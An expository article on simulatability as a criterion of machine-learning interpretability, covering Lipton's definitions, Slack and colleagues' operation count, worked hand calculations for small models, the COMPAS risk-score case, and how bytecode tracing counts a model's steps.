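# Simulatability as a criterion of model interpretability, and the operation count used to measure it

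## What does it mean to run a model by hand?

In machine learning, simulatability is the degree to which a person, given a model and an input, can work out the model's output in reasonable time. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Zachary Lipton, 2016) lists it as one of several things researchers have meant by calling a model "interpretable". *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) proposes a proxy for it, the operation count, which is the number of elementary steps a model performs on one input.

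A model, in this sense, is a calculation that turns an input into an output. The input is a list of features, such as a person's age, income and number of late payments, and the output may be a number, a category or a yes or no. By the definition in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, even an algebraic function of x and y counts as a model. The numbers inside the function are the model's parameters. In ordinary programming a programmer picks such numbers, but in machine learning a training procedure adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs on a set of examples come close to the known answers.

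After training, a model's parameters are fixed, and each use of the model is a run, or inference, which computes an output from an input. Some runs are short enough to try with pencil and paper, though nobody proposes to train a model that way. To do a run by hand, a person needs the input, the structure of the calculation (what to multiply by what, and in which order) and the value of every parameter the run uses.

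### Some small models and their runs

Logistic regression is a good first example because the whole model fits on one line. The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−total)), where e is about 2.718. A threshold, usually 0.5, turns the probability into a yes-or-no answer.

Take a model with two features, a and b, whose weights are 0.5 and 1.5 and whose constant is 0.2. The input is a = 2, b = −1. The run goes:

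- 0.5 × 2 = 1
- 1.5 × (−1) = −1.5
- 1 − 1.5 + 0.2 = −0.3
- 1 / (1 + e^0.3) ≈ 1 / 2.35 ≈ 0.43

The probability is below 0.5, so the answer is "no". Slack and colleagues gave people with no training in the method much the same calculation as a worksheet with blanks. Participants had to multiply across, add down, add the constant, convert the total to a probability, and mark "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. The worksheet rounded e to 2.7 and suggested typing the last formula into Google's search bar. With or without that rounding, the result here is 0.426. The textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* points out that the logistic function gives exactly 0.5 when the total is 0, so a negative total always means "no", and anyone who knows this can stop at −0.3 without computing the exponential.

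Running a decision tree takes no arithmetic. The tree is a set of yes/no questions about the input, usually drawn with the first question (the root) at the top and the possible outputs (the leaves) at the bottom. Google's *Decision trees*, a page from an online course, has a toy example that sorts animals using the questions "Does it have at least three legs?" and "Does it have at least three eyes?" For an animal with four legs and two eyes, the answers are yes and then no, which lead to the leaf "dog".

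The input used above can be run through a tree with three questions. The first question is whether a is greater than 1. If it is, the next question is whether b is greater than 0; if not, the next question is whether b is greater than 3. On both branches, the answer to the second question is the output. With a = 2 and b = −1, the first answer is yes and the second is no, so the output is "no". A person can finish this run after reading only two of the three questions, without checking whether b is greater than 3.

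The two models agree on this input, but they are different functions, and raising b from −1 to −0.5 makes them disagree. In the logistic regression, the product for b becomes −0.75, the total becomes 0.45, and the probability rises to about 0.61, so the answer changes to "yes". In the tree, b is still not greater than 0, so the answer stays "no". Working out how such a change affects a known output is a what-if task. It is often quicker than a fresh run because the unchanged product for a doesn't need to be computed again.

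A neural network consists of units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as logistic regression does, and then applies a simple non-linear function to the total. One common function leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

A worksheet from Slack and colleagues' study shows how a person runs a neural network by hand for the inputs a = −85 and b = −17. The first neuron has weights of −2.42 and 0 and a constant of 0.84, which gives a total of 206.54. This total is positive, so it stays the same. Another neuron in the same layer has a total of −112.91, which becomes 0. Each of the three neurons in the second layer takes all three results from the first. A last sum combines the second layer's results and goes through the logistic function, and the answer is "no". The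 whole calculation takes seven weighted sums and eighteen multiplications. All three neurons in the second layer come out at 0, so the final total is just the last constant, −4.78, but the person filling in the worksheet can't know this until most of the multiplying is done. No step is harder than a step of logistic regression, but there are more of them, and an early mistake can make every later result wrong.

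A decision set is a collection of independent if-then rules that a reader can apply in any order. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) gives an example learned from medical data, in which one rule assigns the diagnosis "lung cancer" to a smoker aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness.

### The lawyer and the risk score

To show why someone might run a model by hand, Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score, a model's estimate of how likely the client is to offend again. A court may rely on this score, so the lawyer may want to run the model to verify that it produces that score for the client. The lawyer may also want to argue that the score would have been different if some detail about the client had changed slightly, which is a what-if task.

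The example is hypothetical, but courts in the United States do use such scores, and a lawyer cannot always calculate them by hand. The best-known, COMPAS, draws on 137 variables from a questionnaire. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reproduces the formula for its violence score from the documentation. The formula is a weighted sum like the one above, with terms for the defendant's age, age at first arrest, history of violence, education and work, and history of noncompliance. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, published the formula with the letter w in place of the weights and did not disclose their values, so a lawyer who had the formula and the client's answers still could not calculate the score.

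A Wisconsin defendant named Loomis took this problem to court, objecting, among other things, that no one outside the company could test whether the score was valid. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him because he knew which factors COMPAS considered. As *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, the court did not address the fact that he could not examine how much each of his answers had counted. He knew the model's features but not their weights, and no one can run a model by hand without both.

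The published formula may also be wrong. Rudin and colleagues compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with the ages of the people scored, and found that the scores do not seem to vary with age in a straight line, as the formula implies they should. Only the company can confirm this. If they are right, a lawyer who had obtained the weights and trusted the documentation would have been running a different model from the one that scored the client.

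*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) calculates that if the people who type in the 130-odd entries get 1% of them wrong, more than half of all questionnaires will contain at least one error. (With 130 entries and independent errors, the share is about 73%.) Redoing the calculation with the same mistyped entry only reproduces the wrong score, so the lawyer also has to check the entries against the client's record, which is far less work when there are few of them. A few entries may be enough, since Rudin and colleagues cite several studies in which simple models built on age and counts of past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as opaque ones. They write that a judge could memorise such a model and compute the score without a calculator.

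The lawyer example seems to support disclosure more strongly than hand calculation. With the formula, the weights and a laptop, the lawyer could check the score in a second without doing any arithmetic. It would take experiments to find out whether a person gains anything more by working through the steps.

### What "interpretable" was supposed to mean

Models that people can follow are usually called "interpretable", but Lipton found in 2016 that the word had no agreed meaning. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) reported little consensus on what interpretability is or how to evaluate it, and they described the usual standard as "you'll know it when you see it". They defined interpretability as the ability to give people an explanation or presentation that they can understand. This definition is sensible, but it gives no test for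 whether something is understandable.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) still complained in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* that the field had no agreed definition of interpretability, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) treats the question of which formal conditions make a model interpretable as open. Simulatability is appealing in this situation because an observer can check whether someone who tries to run a model arrives at its output, and can time the attempt.

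Running a model by hand gives people only part of the understanding they want, however. Slack and colleagues distinguish global interpretability, which means understanding the entire model with all its decision paths, from local interpretability, which means understanding what the model does with one input and with small deviations from it. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples, an astronomer who asks which features govern how galaxies form wants the general pattern, while someone whose loan application a bank has rejected wants the reasons for that one decision. The lawyer, like the loan applicant, wants local understanding, which a run by hand provides.

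A person can follow a single run of a model without understanding the whole model. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) remark that it is hard to imagine anyone finding a decision tree with 5,000 nodes as interpretable as one with five. This is surely right about the whole tree. But if the large tree is evenly balanced, a single run takes only about a dozen answers, and a person could work through those in a minute or two while learning next to nothing about the other branches. Nor is it feasible to cover the whole model one run at a time. Barbiero and colleagues propose to call a model fully interpretable for a user if the user's own reasoning and the model's calculation lead to the same result on every possible input. They add that checking this case by case is hopeless, because an image of ten by ten black-or-white pixels already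 has 2^100 possible inputs, or about 10^30.

Even for single runs, measuring how well people can run a model by hand requires experiments with people, which are slow and expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that such experiments take time, money and ethics board approval, which may be more than a machine learning researcher can muster. Slack and colleagues, who call controlled studies like these "delicate and time-consuming", ran three pilots before their main study, for which they recruited 1,000 people at $3.50 each. Such studies are impractical for a developer who wants to compare many candidate models quickly.

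Researchers therefore want a proxy, a quantity that is easy to compute and can be used in place of one that is hard to measure. The number of nodes in a tree is a proxy for how hard the tree is to understand, as is the number of features with a non-zero weight for a logistic regression. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how one would compare a model that uses few features with a model that uses few prototypes (stored examples to which it compares new cases). The two counts alone can't answer this because they measure different things. The operation count might avoid the problem because it applies to every type of model, including trees, weighted sums and neural networks. But Doshi-Velez and Kim say that any proxy should be checked against the performance of real people before it is used.

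## How did simulatability become a criterion of interpretability?

Lipton named simulatability in 2016, but for decades before that people had been looking for programs that a person could follow step by step, and doctors were already using some.

### Programs people could follow before 2016

An early case is a chess program that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented in 1977 for the endgame of king and queen against king and rook. He had worked out the best move for every position in advance and stored the results in a table of about four million entries, so each run of the program was a single look-up. The side with the queen should nearly always win, and chess masters ordinarily do against human opponents. But as van Emden and Vellino recount in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, two International Masters repeatedly failed to beat the table's defence at a conference in Toronto.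 They then wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence, but nobody could tell them, because the table held only positions and moves.

Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher, drew two requirements from cases like this. A program should be human-executable, meaning that a person could carry it out, and human-intelligible, meaning that they could see why its steps make sense. Thompson's table would be executable if someone printed it like a telephone directory, but it is not intelligible. A program that contains only the rules of chess and searches every continuation is intelligible, since it is short enough to read and check, but no person could execute it because there are too many layers of moves and replies to keep track of. Michie's "human window" is the range of programs between these extremes that a person can both execute and understand, such as a list of rules that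 each recommend a move for a whole class of positions.

Michie's interest in this was practical. Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, describe the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979, when between 100 and 200 alarms went off within minutes and the operators could not work out what was wrong. They argue that engineers have to design such systems from the start so that the people in charge can understand them.

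Doctors, meanwhile, used models small enough to work out at the bedside. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (Ustun and Rudin, 2015) describes medical scoring systems that let a physician make a quick prediction without extensive training or a computer. One of them, CHADS2, estimates the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A patient gets one point each for recent heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke or a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. A 78-year-old with high blood pressure and an earlier stroke scores 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

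A panel of physicians agreed on the points for CHADS2. The points in SAPS II, a score for the risk of death in intensive care, are logistic regression weights multiplied by ten and rounded to whole numbers. Rounding makes the sum easier to do by hand but can make the predictions worse, so Ustun and Rudin developed a training method that looks for small whole-number weights from the start.

*Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Predictive Scoring Systems* (Ustun, Tracà and Rudin, 2013), an earlier paper on the same method, comes close to defining interpretability as ease of hand calculation. It describes scoring systems as interpretable because users only have to add, subtract and multiply a few meaningful numbers. In its breast cancer example, a doctor adds three ratings of the cells in a sample (clump thickness, uniformity of cell size and bare nuclei) and subtracts 10. A positive result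 means "malignant", so ratings of 5, 4 and 3, which give 2, are classified as malignant. The method's error rate was 3.7% in tests on 683 cases, the same as ordinary logistic regression and one percentage point above random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees.

Experiments on how well people use models also came before Lipton's paper. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared trees and if-then rules with decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions in a grid with an output for each. The participants had no experience with such models. According to a summary in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014), the participants answered questions faster, more accurately and more confidently with tables than with trees or rules. Larger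 models made them slower, less accurate and less confident. They also found it considerably harder to answer logical questions about a model, such as whether it confirms a general statement, than to classify a new case with it.

Piltaver and colleagues then designed their own survey on decision trees. In one task, people classify a case, and in another, they identify which features of the case would have to change for the tree to classify it differently. The survey software records how long each answer takes and whether it is correct. Piltaver and colleagues also note that researchers usually measure a tree's complexity by counting either all its nodes or leaves, or the nodes on one branch. Lipton soon based a distinction on almost the same two counts.

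### Lipton's argument

Lipton examined the word "interpretable", which papers applied to their models without defining it. He introduced no new model or experiment. He considered whether everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, but concluded from the literature that the term was ill-defined and that claims about it had a "quasi-scientific character". He particularly doubted the common claim that linear models, such as logistic regression, are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. He presented the paper at a workshop in 2016, and *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, reprinted it in 2018 with some rewording but the same argument.

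Lipton first separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc interpretability, which concerns explanations produced after the model is trained. For example, a second model might generate a sentence to justify each output, or a program might highlight the parts of an image that most affect the result. Such explanations can be useful without describing the model's calculation, and they don't require replacing an accurate model with a simpler one. They can also mislead, and Lipton compares them to the reasons people give for their own decisions, mentioning admissions decisions in which talk of "leadership" or "originality" disguised racial or gender discrimination.

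He then divides transparency into three properties:

- **Simulatability** concerns the whole model, and whether a person can take it in and work through it.
- **Decomposability** concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation should have an intuitive explanation, as when a question in a tree asks whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150.
- **Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution, whereas deep learning came with no such guarantee.

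A model can have one of these properties and lack another. A short weighted sum of anonymous features is easy to calculate, but it isn't decomposable, because nobody can say what the features stand for. Even when a feature is familiar, its weight may not mean what it seems to mean. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

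Lipton's account of simulatability contains two different requirements, though he seems to offer the second as an explanation of the first. He writes that a model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person can "contemplate the entire model at once". He also writes that, to fully understand a model, a person should be able to take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output.

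A very small model can meet both demands. Ustun and colleagues give a score that uses three yes/no features to predict whether a young person who grew up in care will commit a violent crime. It subtracts 10 for past petty theft, adds 9 for past use of a weapon, subtracts 9 if the person has ever had a job, and subtracts 1 in every case. Of the eight possible inputs, only one gives a positive total, which is a person who has used a weapon, has no record of petty theft and has never had a job. Anyone who notices this has the whole model in mind and no longer needs to add. They may also notice that petty theft lowers the predicted risk, which looks odd. Thompson's chess table meets only the demand that a person be able to step through the calculation. A person could look up a move in a minute or so, but could never contemplate four million entries at once.

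Lipton admits that what counts as a "reasonable time" is subjective, but he adds that, because human cognition is so limited, the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Suppose one person will spend a minute on a run and another a 40-hour working week, which is 2,400 times as long. If a multiplication by hand takes ten seconds, the first person will give up after 6 multiplications and the second after 14,400. They will disagree about the small neural network in Slack and colleagues' worksheet, whose eighteen multiplications take three minutes. But both will reject a network that needs a billion multiplications, since these would take more than 300 years. The condition therefore rules out very large models but leaves a wide range of small and medium-sized ones in dispute.

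### Model size and the length of a run

Lipton noticed that the total number of nodes in a decision tree may grow much faster than the length of the path from the root to a leaf, which is all that a run uses. He therefore suggested that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a run. The operation count that Slack and colleagues proposed three years later measures the computation.

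The gap is easy to work out for a balanced tree, in which every path has the same number of questions. Each extra level adds one question to a run but roughly doubles the size of the tree:

| Questions in one run | Questions in the whole tree |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 |

A full tree with d levels of yes-or-no questions has 2^d − 1 questions in total, but each input passes through only d of them. The gap between these numbers depends on the tree's shape. If one answer to every question leads straight to an output and the other leads to the next question, the tree is a chain, and some inputs pass through every question.

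Logistic regression has no such gap between size and run length, because every run uses every weight. A model with 50 features has 50 weights to read and 50 products to calculate. The same is true of a simple neural network like the one in the worksheet, where each neuron uses every result from the previous layer, unless the person doing the calculation finds a shortcut. For these models, size is also at least a rough measure of run length. This may be why papers on sparse linear models (models with few non-zero weights) could treat a low number of weights as interpretability without specifying a subtype.

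Michie's chess programs show how far apart the subtypes can be. Thompson's table is enormous but takes very little computation to run, while the program that contains only the rules is tiny but takes an enormous amount. Lipton, who does not cite Michie, discusses only models like the table, whose size grows faster than the computation needed to run them. The rules-only program also matters for his definition, because a person can read all of it in one sitting but has no hope of running it by hand.

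Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not interpretable in themselves. A linear model with enough features, an unwieldy enough list of rules or a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network.

Lipton's comparison is plainly right for linear models. A logistic regression with 1,000 features needs 1,000 multiplications, so the worksheet network, with its eighteen, is both smaller and quicker to run. The comparison is less clear for deep trees, because it depends on the subtype, and Lipton does not say which he means. A balanced tree with eighteen levels has 262,143 questions, too many for anyone to take in as a whole. But running it takes only eighteen yes/no answers, which most people would surely prefer to eighteen multiplications with decimals and the additions that go with them. A tree would have to be far deeper,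 and probably very lopsided, before it became harder to run than the network.

He says that any claim about interpretability should fix a specific definition, and his comparison of linear models with deep networks shows why. He argues that linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but that they lose simulatability when they have too many features, and decomposability when engineers have to process the features heavily to make the predictions accurate enough. He also doesn't think that transparency is always worth having. Doctors may find it easier to trust a transparent model, but if a less transparent one would improve health care more, insisting on transparency could be a concession to prejudice against new methods.

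### From a definition to a test

Lipton's paper leaves open how to test whether people can simulate a particular model. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim considered how to test interpretability in general and distinguished three levels of evaluation.

The most demanding kind of evaluation is application-grounded, in which real users do a real task. If researchers build a model to help doctors diagnose a disease, they should test whether doctors diagnose it better with the model's explanations, and compare this with how much explanations from other people help. Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task, so researchers can recruit members of the public instead of specialists. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and relies on a proxy, such as a count of nodes, weights or operations.

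Two of the simplified tasks test simulation. In forward simulation, a person gets an explanation and an input and has to say what the model will output. The correct answer is the model's output even when the model is wrong, so if it mistakenly rejects a good loan application, the correct answer is "reject". In counterfactual simulation, the person also gets the output and has to say what would need to change for the model to produce a different one. Piltaver and colleagues had included almost the same task in their survey. In a what-if task, the person instead gets the change and has to predict the new output, but Doshi-Velez and Kim allow for variants.

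Forward simulation is broader than Lipton's definition because the explanation can be either the model itself or something produced afterward to explain a model that nobody can inspect. With the latter, a participant might predict the output correctly without stepping through any of the model's calculations. Researchers later relied on this when they tested whether explanations help people predict the outputs of models too large to run by hand.

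Doshi-Velez and Kim also help clarify "reasonable time" by suggesting that the time a user has to understand an explanation depends on the task. Someone deciding at a patient's bedside needs to understand it quickly, while a scientist or someone investigating discrimination may be willing to spend hours on it. If so, the same model could be simulatable for the investigator but not for the doctor, even if both are equally good at arithmetic.

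Doshi-Velez and Kim insist that researchers validate a proxy on people, whether the proxy is a number or a class of models. When researchers present a new kind of decision tree as progress in interpretable machine learning because it predicts better than older ones, they assume that experiments have already shown that people can understand such trees. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider evaluation by proxy most appropriate once such experiments exist, but they also allow it for methods at an early stage and where experiments on people would be unethical. Huysmans and colleagues' results offer some support for model size as a proxy, since larger models made people slower and less accurate. But people also did better with tables than with trees or rules, so the form of a model seems to matter as well as its size.

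### How surveys fixed the term

Lipton's vocabulary spread quickly. *Interpretability in ML*, an overview on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, builds on his distinction between transparency and post-hoc interpretability. Large surveys also adopted his three kinds of transparency, with some changes.

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) turned the three properties into nested levels in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 publications. In their scheme, every simulatable model is also decomposable, and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent, which makes simulatability the hardest level to reach. Like Lipton, they judge individual models by their complexity, so a neural network with a single neuron counts as simulatable and a system with too many simple rules does not.

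Lipton's definitions do not support this nesting. A person can work out the output of a logistic regression with features called a and b without knowing what a and b stand for, so the model is simulatable in that sense but not decomposable. People can also run the worksheet network by hand, but it lacks algorithmic transparency because its training is not guaranteed to reach a unique solution.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues can nest the levels because they use the terms differently. They call a model simulatable if a person can "think and reason about" it as a whole, which presumably requires knowing what its parts mean. They describe algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to understand how the model gets from an input to an output, though their example still concerns training. Someone who can run a model by hand understands how it gets from input to output, at least for the input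 they used. The nesting is therefore reasonable under their definitions, but a reader who combines it with Lipton's definitions will get the wrong answer for the worksheet network.

Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, present the same three levels and also point out that simple parts are not enough, since nobody could work through a very large number of simple rules "simply by thought". This wording suggests mental calculation, a stricter standard than Lipton's, since he does not rule out pencil and paper. In their table of model types, linear models, trees and rules can be simulatable if they are small and readable enough, but they mark neural networks with several layers "not applicable", whatever their size. Lipton had argued against judging a whole class of models this way, and Slack and colleagues gave their participants a network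 with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) to run.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) still uses the three-part scheme. It compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and labels each method with its main kind of transparency. Decision trees count as simulatable, as does symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Linear and logistic regression count as decomposable, and k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a case by its most similar stored examples, counts as algorithmically transparent.

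These labels apply to whole classes of model, which again fits poorly with Lipton's argument. A logistic regression with three features is surely easier to run by hand than many of the formulas that symbolic regression could have produced, since the search allowed sines, cosines, exponentials and logarithms. The formulas it selected stayed short, however, even on large datasets. Billa and colleagues also limit their standard decision trees to six levels rather than assuming that any tree is simulatable. A run therefore takes at most six answers, and the whole tree has at most 63 questions. At that size, it makes little difference which of Lipton's subtypes one uses.

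The researchers chose the limit of six, and they report no experiment in which people tried to run the trees. They say they did not try to measure interpretability itself because it has no universally accepted and objective metric.

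## How are a model's operations counted?

Lipton suggested that simulatability might depend on how much computation it takes to run the model, but he did not say how to measure that computation. Slack and colleagues ran the model on an input and counted the steps the program performed. They meant the total to represent the work a person would do, "in their head or via a calculator", to reach the same output. They call it a crude approximation, but add that nobody seemed to have studied even this simple a measure.

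Slack and colleagues count two kinds of operations and add the totals. Boolean operations are steps with a yes-or-no result, such as checking whether a is greater than 1. Arithmetic operations include calculations such as additions and multiplications, but also memory accesses, in which the program fetches a stored value. Because of these memory accesses, the count for a tree includes some arithmetic operations, though a person running the tree never adds or multiplies anything.

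Of the three types of model the researchers studied, trees rely mostly on boolean operations, logistic regression relies mostly on arithmetic, and neural networks use both. Counting the two kinds of operation separately let the researchers check whether one was more closely related than the other to people's speed and accuracy. Every operation has the same weight in the total, so multiplying 2.42 by 85 adds as much as a single yes-or-no check.

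### Tracing the program

Slack and colleagues trained their models with scikit-learn, a Python machine learning library. They could not count its operations directly because scikit-learn runs most of its calculations in faster languages such as C, which Python's tracing tools cannot follow. For each of the three types of model, they therefore wrote a plain Python version of the code that computes an output from an input.

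Before running a program, Python translates it into bytecode, a list of simple instructions such as "fetch this value" or "jump ahead if the last result was true". While the program runs, Python can also call a function that the programmer supplies, and this function can keep a tally of steps. By default, Python calls it only once per line of source code. A line that computes 0.5 × a + 1.5 × b + 0.2 takes two multiplications and two additions, but the tally would record one step instead of four.

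Batchelder (2008), in *Wicked hack*, had found a way around this while looking for a better way to check which parts of a program its tests run. Python uses a table of line numbers, stored with the bytecode, to determine where each new line begins. Batchelder rewrote the table so that every instruction appeared to start a new line, which made Python call the tracing function at every instruction.

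Batchelder's demonstration is a three-line program that sets a to 1 and b to 0, checks whether either is non-zero, and prints a greeting if so. Ordinary tracing reported three steps, and tracing with the altered table reported fifteen. A count made this way includes only the instructions that Python executes in a given run. It left out those that examine b, which Python skipped because a was non-zero and the condition was already true.

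Most bytecode instructions are bookkeeping. Of the fifteen in Batchelder's trace, one tests a condition, none adds or multiplies, and the rest mainly fetch, store or print values. Slack and colleagues' tracing function therefore identified each instruction as it ran and tallied only those that corresponded to operations they wanted to count.

Batchelder warned that altering Python's line-number table to trace every instruction would stop working if Python changed how it numbers lines. Python later added an option (*bpo-31344*) to trace every instruction without altering the table, mainly so that developers could test Python itself. Counting the operations of a new type of model would still require writing its prediction step in plain Python, and the count would depend partly on how that code was written.

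### Counting a path through a tree

Slack and colleagues illustrate the count with a decision tree that has two features, a and b. The input a = −80, b = 200 reaches its output after five questions (depth 5) and takes 17 operations, 6 arithmetic and 11 boolean. The input a = −64, b = 115 reaches its output at depth 10 and takes 32 operations, 11 arithmetic and 21 boolean. The researchers expected people to be faster and more accurate on the shorter path.

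As described, the program performs three operations at each question: it accesses memory once, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and checks which branch to follow. That makes 15 operations for five questions and 30 for ten, so the totals of 17 and 32 each include two more.

The extra two operations probably come from the leaf. The copy of scikit-learn's tree code in the Linux distribution Debian (*_tree.pyx*) has a loop that checks whether the current node is a leaf and, if it isn't, compares a feature with a threshold and moves to the next node. At the leaf, the program makes this check once more before leaving the loop, then looks up the output stored there. If the plain Python version works the same way, this adds one boolean and one arithmetic operation.

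Slack and colleagues do not give a general formula, but their figures imply one. For an output at depth d:

- arithmetic operations = d + 1
- boolean operations = 2d + 1
- total = 3d + 2

The formula's three operations per question come from the researchers' own description, and the separate tallies also fit the formula. The two totals alone would be weak evidence for it, because any two points lie on a straight line.

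The small tree from the first example of a run by hand has three questions, of which any input meets two. For a = 2 and b = −1, the formula gives 3 × 2 + 2 = 8 operations:

1. At the first question, the program checks whether it is at a leaf (no), fetches a value, and checks whether a is greater than 1 (yes).
2. At the second question, it checks again whether it is at a leaf (no), fetches a value, and checks whether b is greater than 0 (no).
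3. At the leaf, it checks whether it is at a leaf (yes) and fetches the output, "no".

The formula also shows that the count grows much more slowly than the size of a balanced tree. Going from ten levels to twenty makes the tree about a thousand times as large but raises the count for a run only from 32 to 62.

### Counting with pencil and paper

A similar count for a weighted sum is easy to make by hand if the counting rule is explicit. One possible rule counts each multiplication, addition and comparison as one operation, and looking up a number as none. Converting a total into a probability counts as four operations: changing the sign of the total, raising e to that power, adding 1, and dividing 1 by the result.

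The logistic regression with weights of 0.5 and 1.5 then takes 9 operations: two multiplications, one addition to combine the products, another to add the constant, four operations to compute the probability, and one comparison of that probability with 0.5.

The same rule applies to the network in Slack and colleagues' worksheet, which has two inputs, two layers of three neurons and a final sum. Each neuron in the first layer needs 5 operations: two multiplications, two additions and one step to replace a negative total with 0. Each neuron in the second layer has three inputs, so it needs 7. The final sum takes 6 operations, and the probability and the comparison take another 5. The total is 3 × 5 + 3 × 7 + 6 + 5 = 47.

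| Kind of step | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications | 2 | 18 |
| Additions | 2 | 18 |
| Replacing a negative total with 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Turning the total into a probability | 4 | 4 |
| Comparing the probability with 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **9** | **47** |

These counts differ from those Slack and colleagues obtained by tracing, which also include memory accesses and depend on the details of their code. They also can't be compared with the 8 operations for the small tree, which were counted by a different rule. By the pencil-and-paper rule, that tree takes only 2 operations, since the person makes two comparisons and can see at a glance when they have reached a leaf. The logistic regression takes 9 by the same rule, so comparing its 9 with the tree's 8 would wrongly suggest that the two models take about the same work.

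The pencil-and-paper counts grow linearly with the number of features, n. Each new feature adds one multiplication and one addition to a logistic regression, so its count is 2n + 5. In the network, each new feature adds both operations to each of the three neurons in the first layer, so the count is 6n + 35. Slack and colleagues used datasets with two, four and eight features. For these, the formulas give 9, 13 and 21 operations for logistic regression and 47, 59 and 83 for the network. The largest count for logistic regression is well below the smallest for the network. Slack and colleagues likewise report that their traced counts for the two model types do not overlap.

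It is unclear which network the researchers used. The paper and its shorter 2019 workshop version describe an input layer, one hidden layer of three nodes and an output layer, but the worksheet has two layers of three neurons before the final sum. The researchers may have called the first three neurons the input layer, since the worksheet has three pages of calculation, one per layer. However, an input layer normally holds the features without calculating anything, so most readers would take the text to mean a smaller network.

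With a single layer of three neurons, a two-feature network would take 15 + 11 = 26 operations instead of 47, and an eight-feature network would take 62 instead of 83. Even with this smaller count, every network would take more operations than the largest logistic regression, so that comparison doesn't show which description is right. The worksheet is probably the better guide to what participants did, because it shows the calculation they had to carry out.

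### Why the input changes the count only for trees

A program that runs a tree stops when it reaches a leaf, and in a lopsided tree this can happen much sooner for some inputs than for others. If the tree is a chain of ten questions, each with one answer that leads straight to an output, the formula gives 5 operations for an input that reaches an output after the first question and 32 for one that reaches the last question.

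Logistic regression uses every weight on every run. If a feature is 0, a person can see that its product is 0, but the program still performs the multiplication, which counts as one operation. The same is true of the network. In the worksheet example, all three neurons in the second layer output 0, but the last three multiplications still count.

Slack and colleagues report that the counts for logistic regression and neural networks do not vary with the input. If the training data and the shape of the network are fixed, each of these models has the same count on every run. A decision tree's count depends on the path the input takes, so a developer who wanted one number for the whole tree would have to choose a measure, such as the longest path or the average over typical inputs. These two could differ greatly in a lopsided tree.

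The same difference affects what-if tasks. For a tree, Slack and colleagues count the operations in a fresh run on the changed input. Even a tiny change can make this count very different from the original, since in the lopsided tree it might move an input from the first exit to the last. For the other two models, they give the what-if task the same count as the original run, even though participants could see their earlier working and might not have to redo all of it. They add the two counts to get a total for both tasks, which by the pencil-and-paper rule would be 18 for the two-feature logistic regression.

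They admit that it would be more surprising for the count to predict success on what-if tasks than on ordinary runs. Someone who predicts the effect of a change without running the model again does not perform the counted operations, so any relationship between the count and success would have to be less direct.

### Older ways of counting

Researchers counted operations to measure work long before anyone applied the idea to interpretability. In the late 1940s, the mathematician Alan Turing's *Rounding-off Errors in Matrix Processes* compared methods for solving sets of linear equations, which people still often solved by hand. Turing proposed counting the operations in a process, including additions, multiplications, divisions, writing down numbers and looking up figures in tables, and giving each kind a weight. Like Slack and colleagues, he called the measure crude.

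In practice, Turing counted only multiplications and the numbers someone had to write down, since these made up most of the work with matrices. He counted a division as two multiplications, which he thought was a little too much. One method required so much writing that Turing considered this a serious disadvantage for hand work, though the method might be the best one for an electronic computer. The work a calculation takes can therefore depend on whether a person or a machine does it, and Slack and colleagues estimate the person's work by counting the machine's steps.

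Software engineers have also tried to measure how hard programs are to understand, usually without running them. The best-known measure is cyclomatic complexity, which *A Complexity Measure* (McCabe, 1976) introduced to help programmers divide large programs into parts they could test and maintain. McCabe draws a program as a graph in which each node is a block of code without branches and each edge is a possible move from one block to another. The complexity is e − n + 2p, where e is the number of edges, n the number of nodes and p the number of separate pieces. For a single program, p is 1 and the complexity equals the number of conditions plus one.

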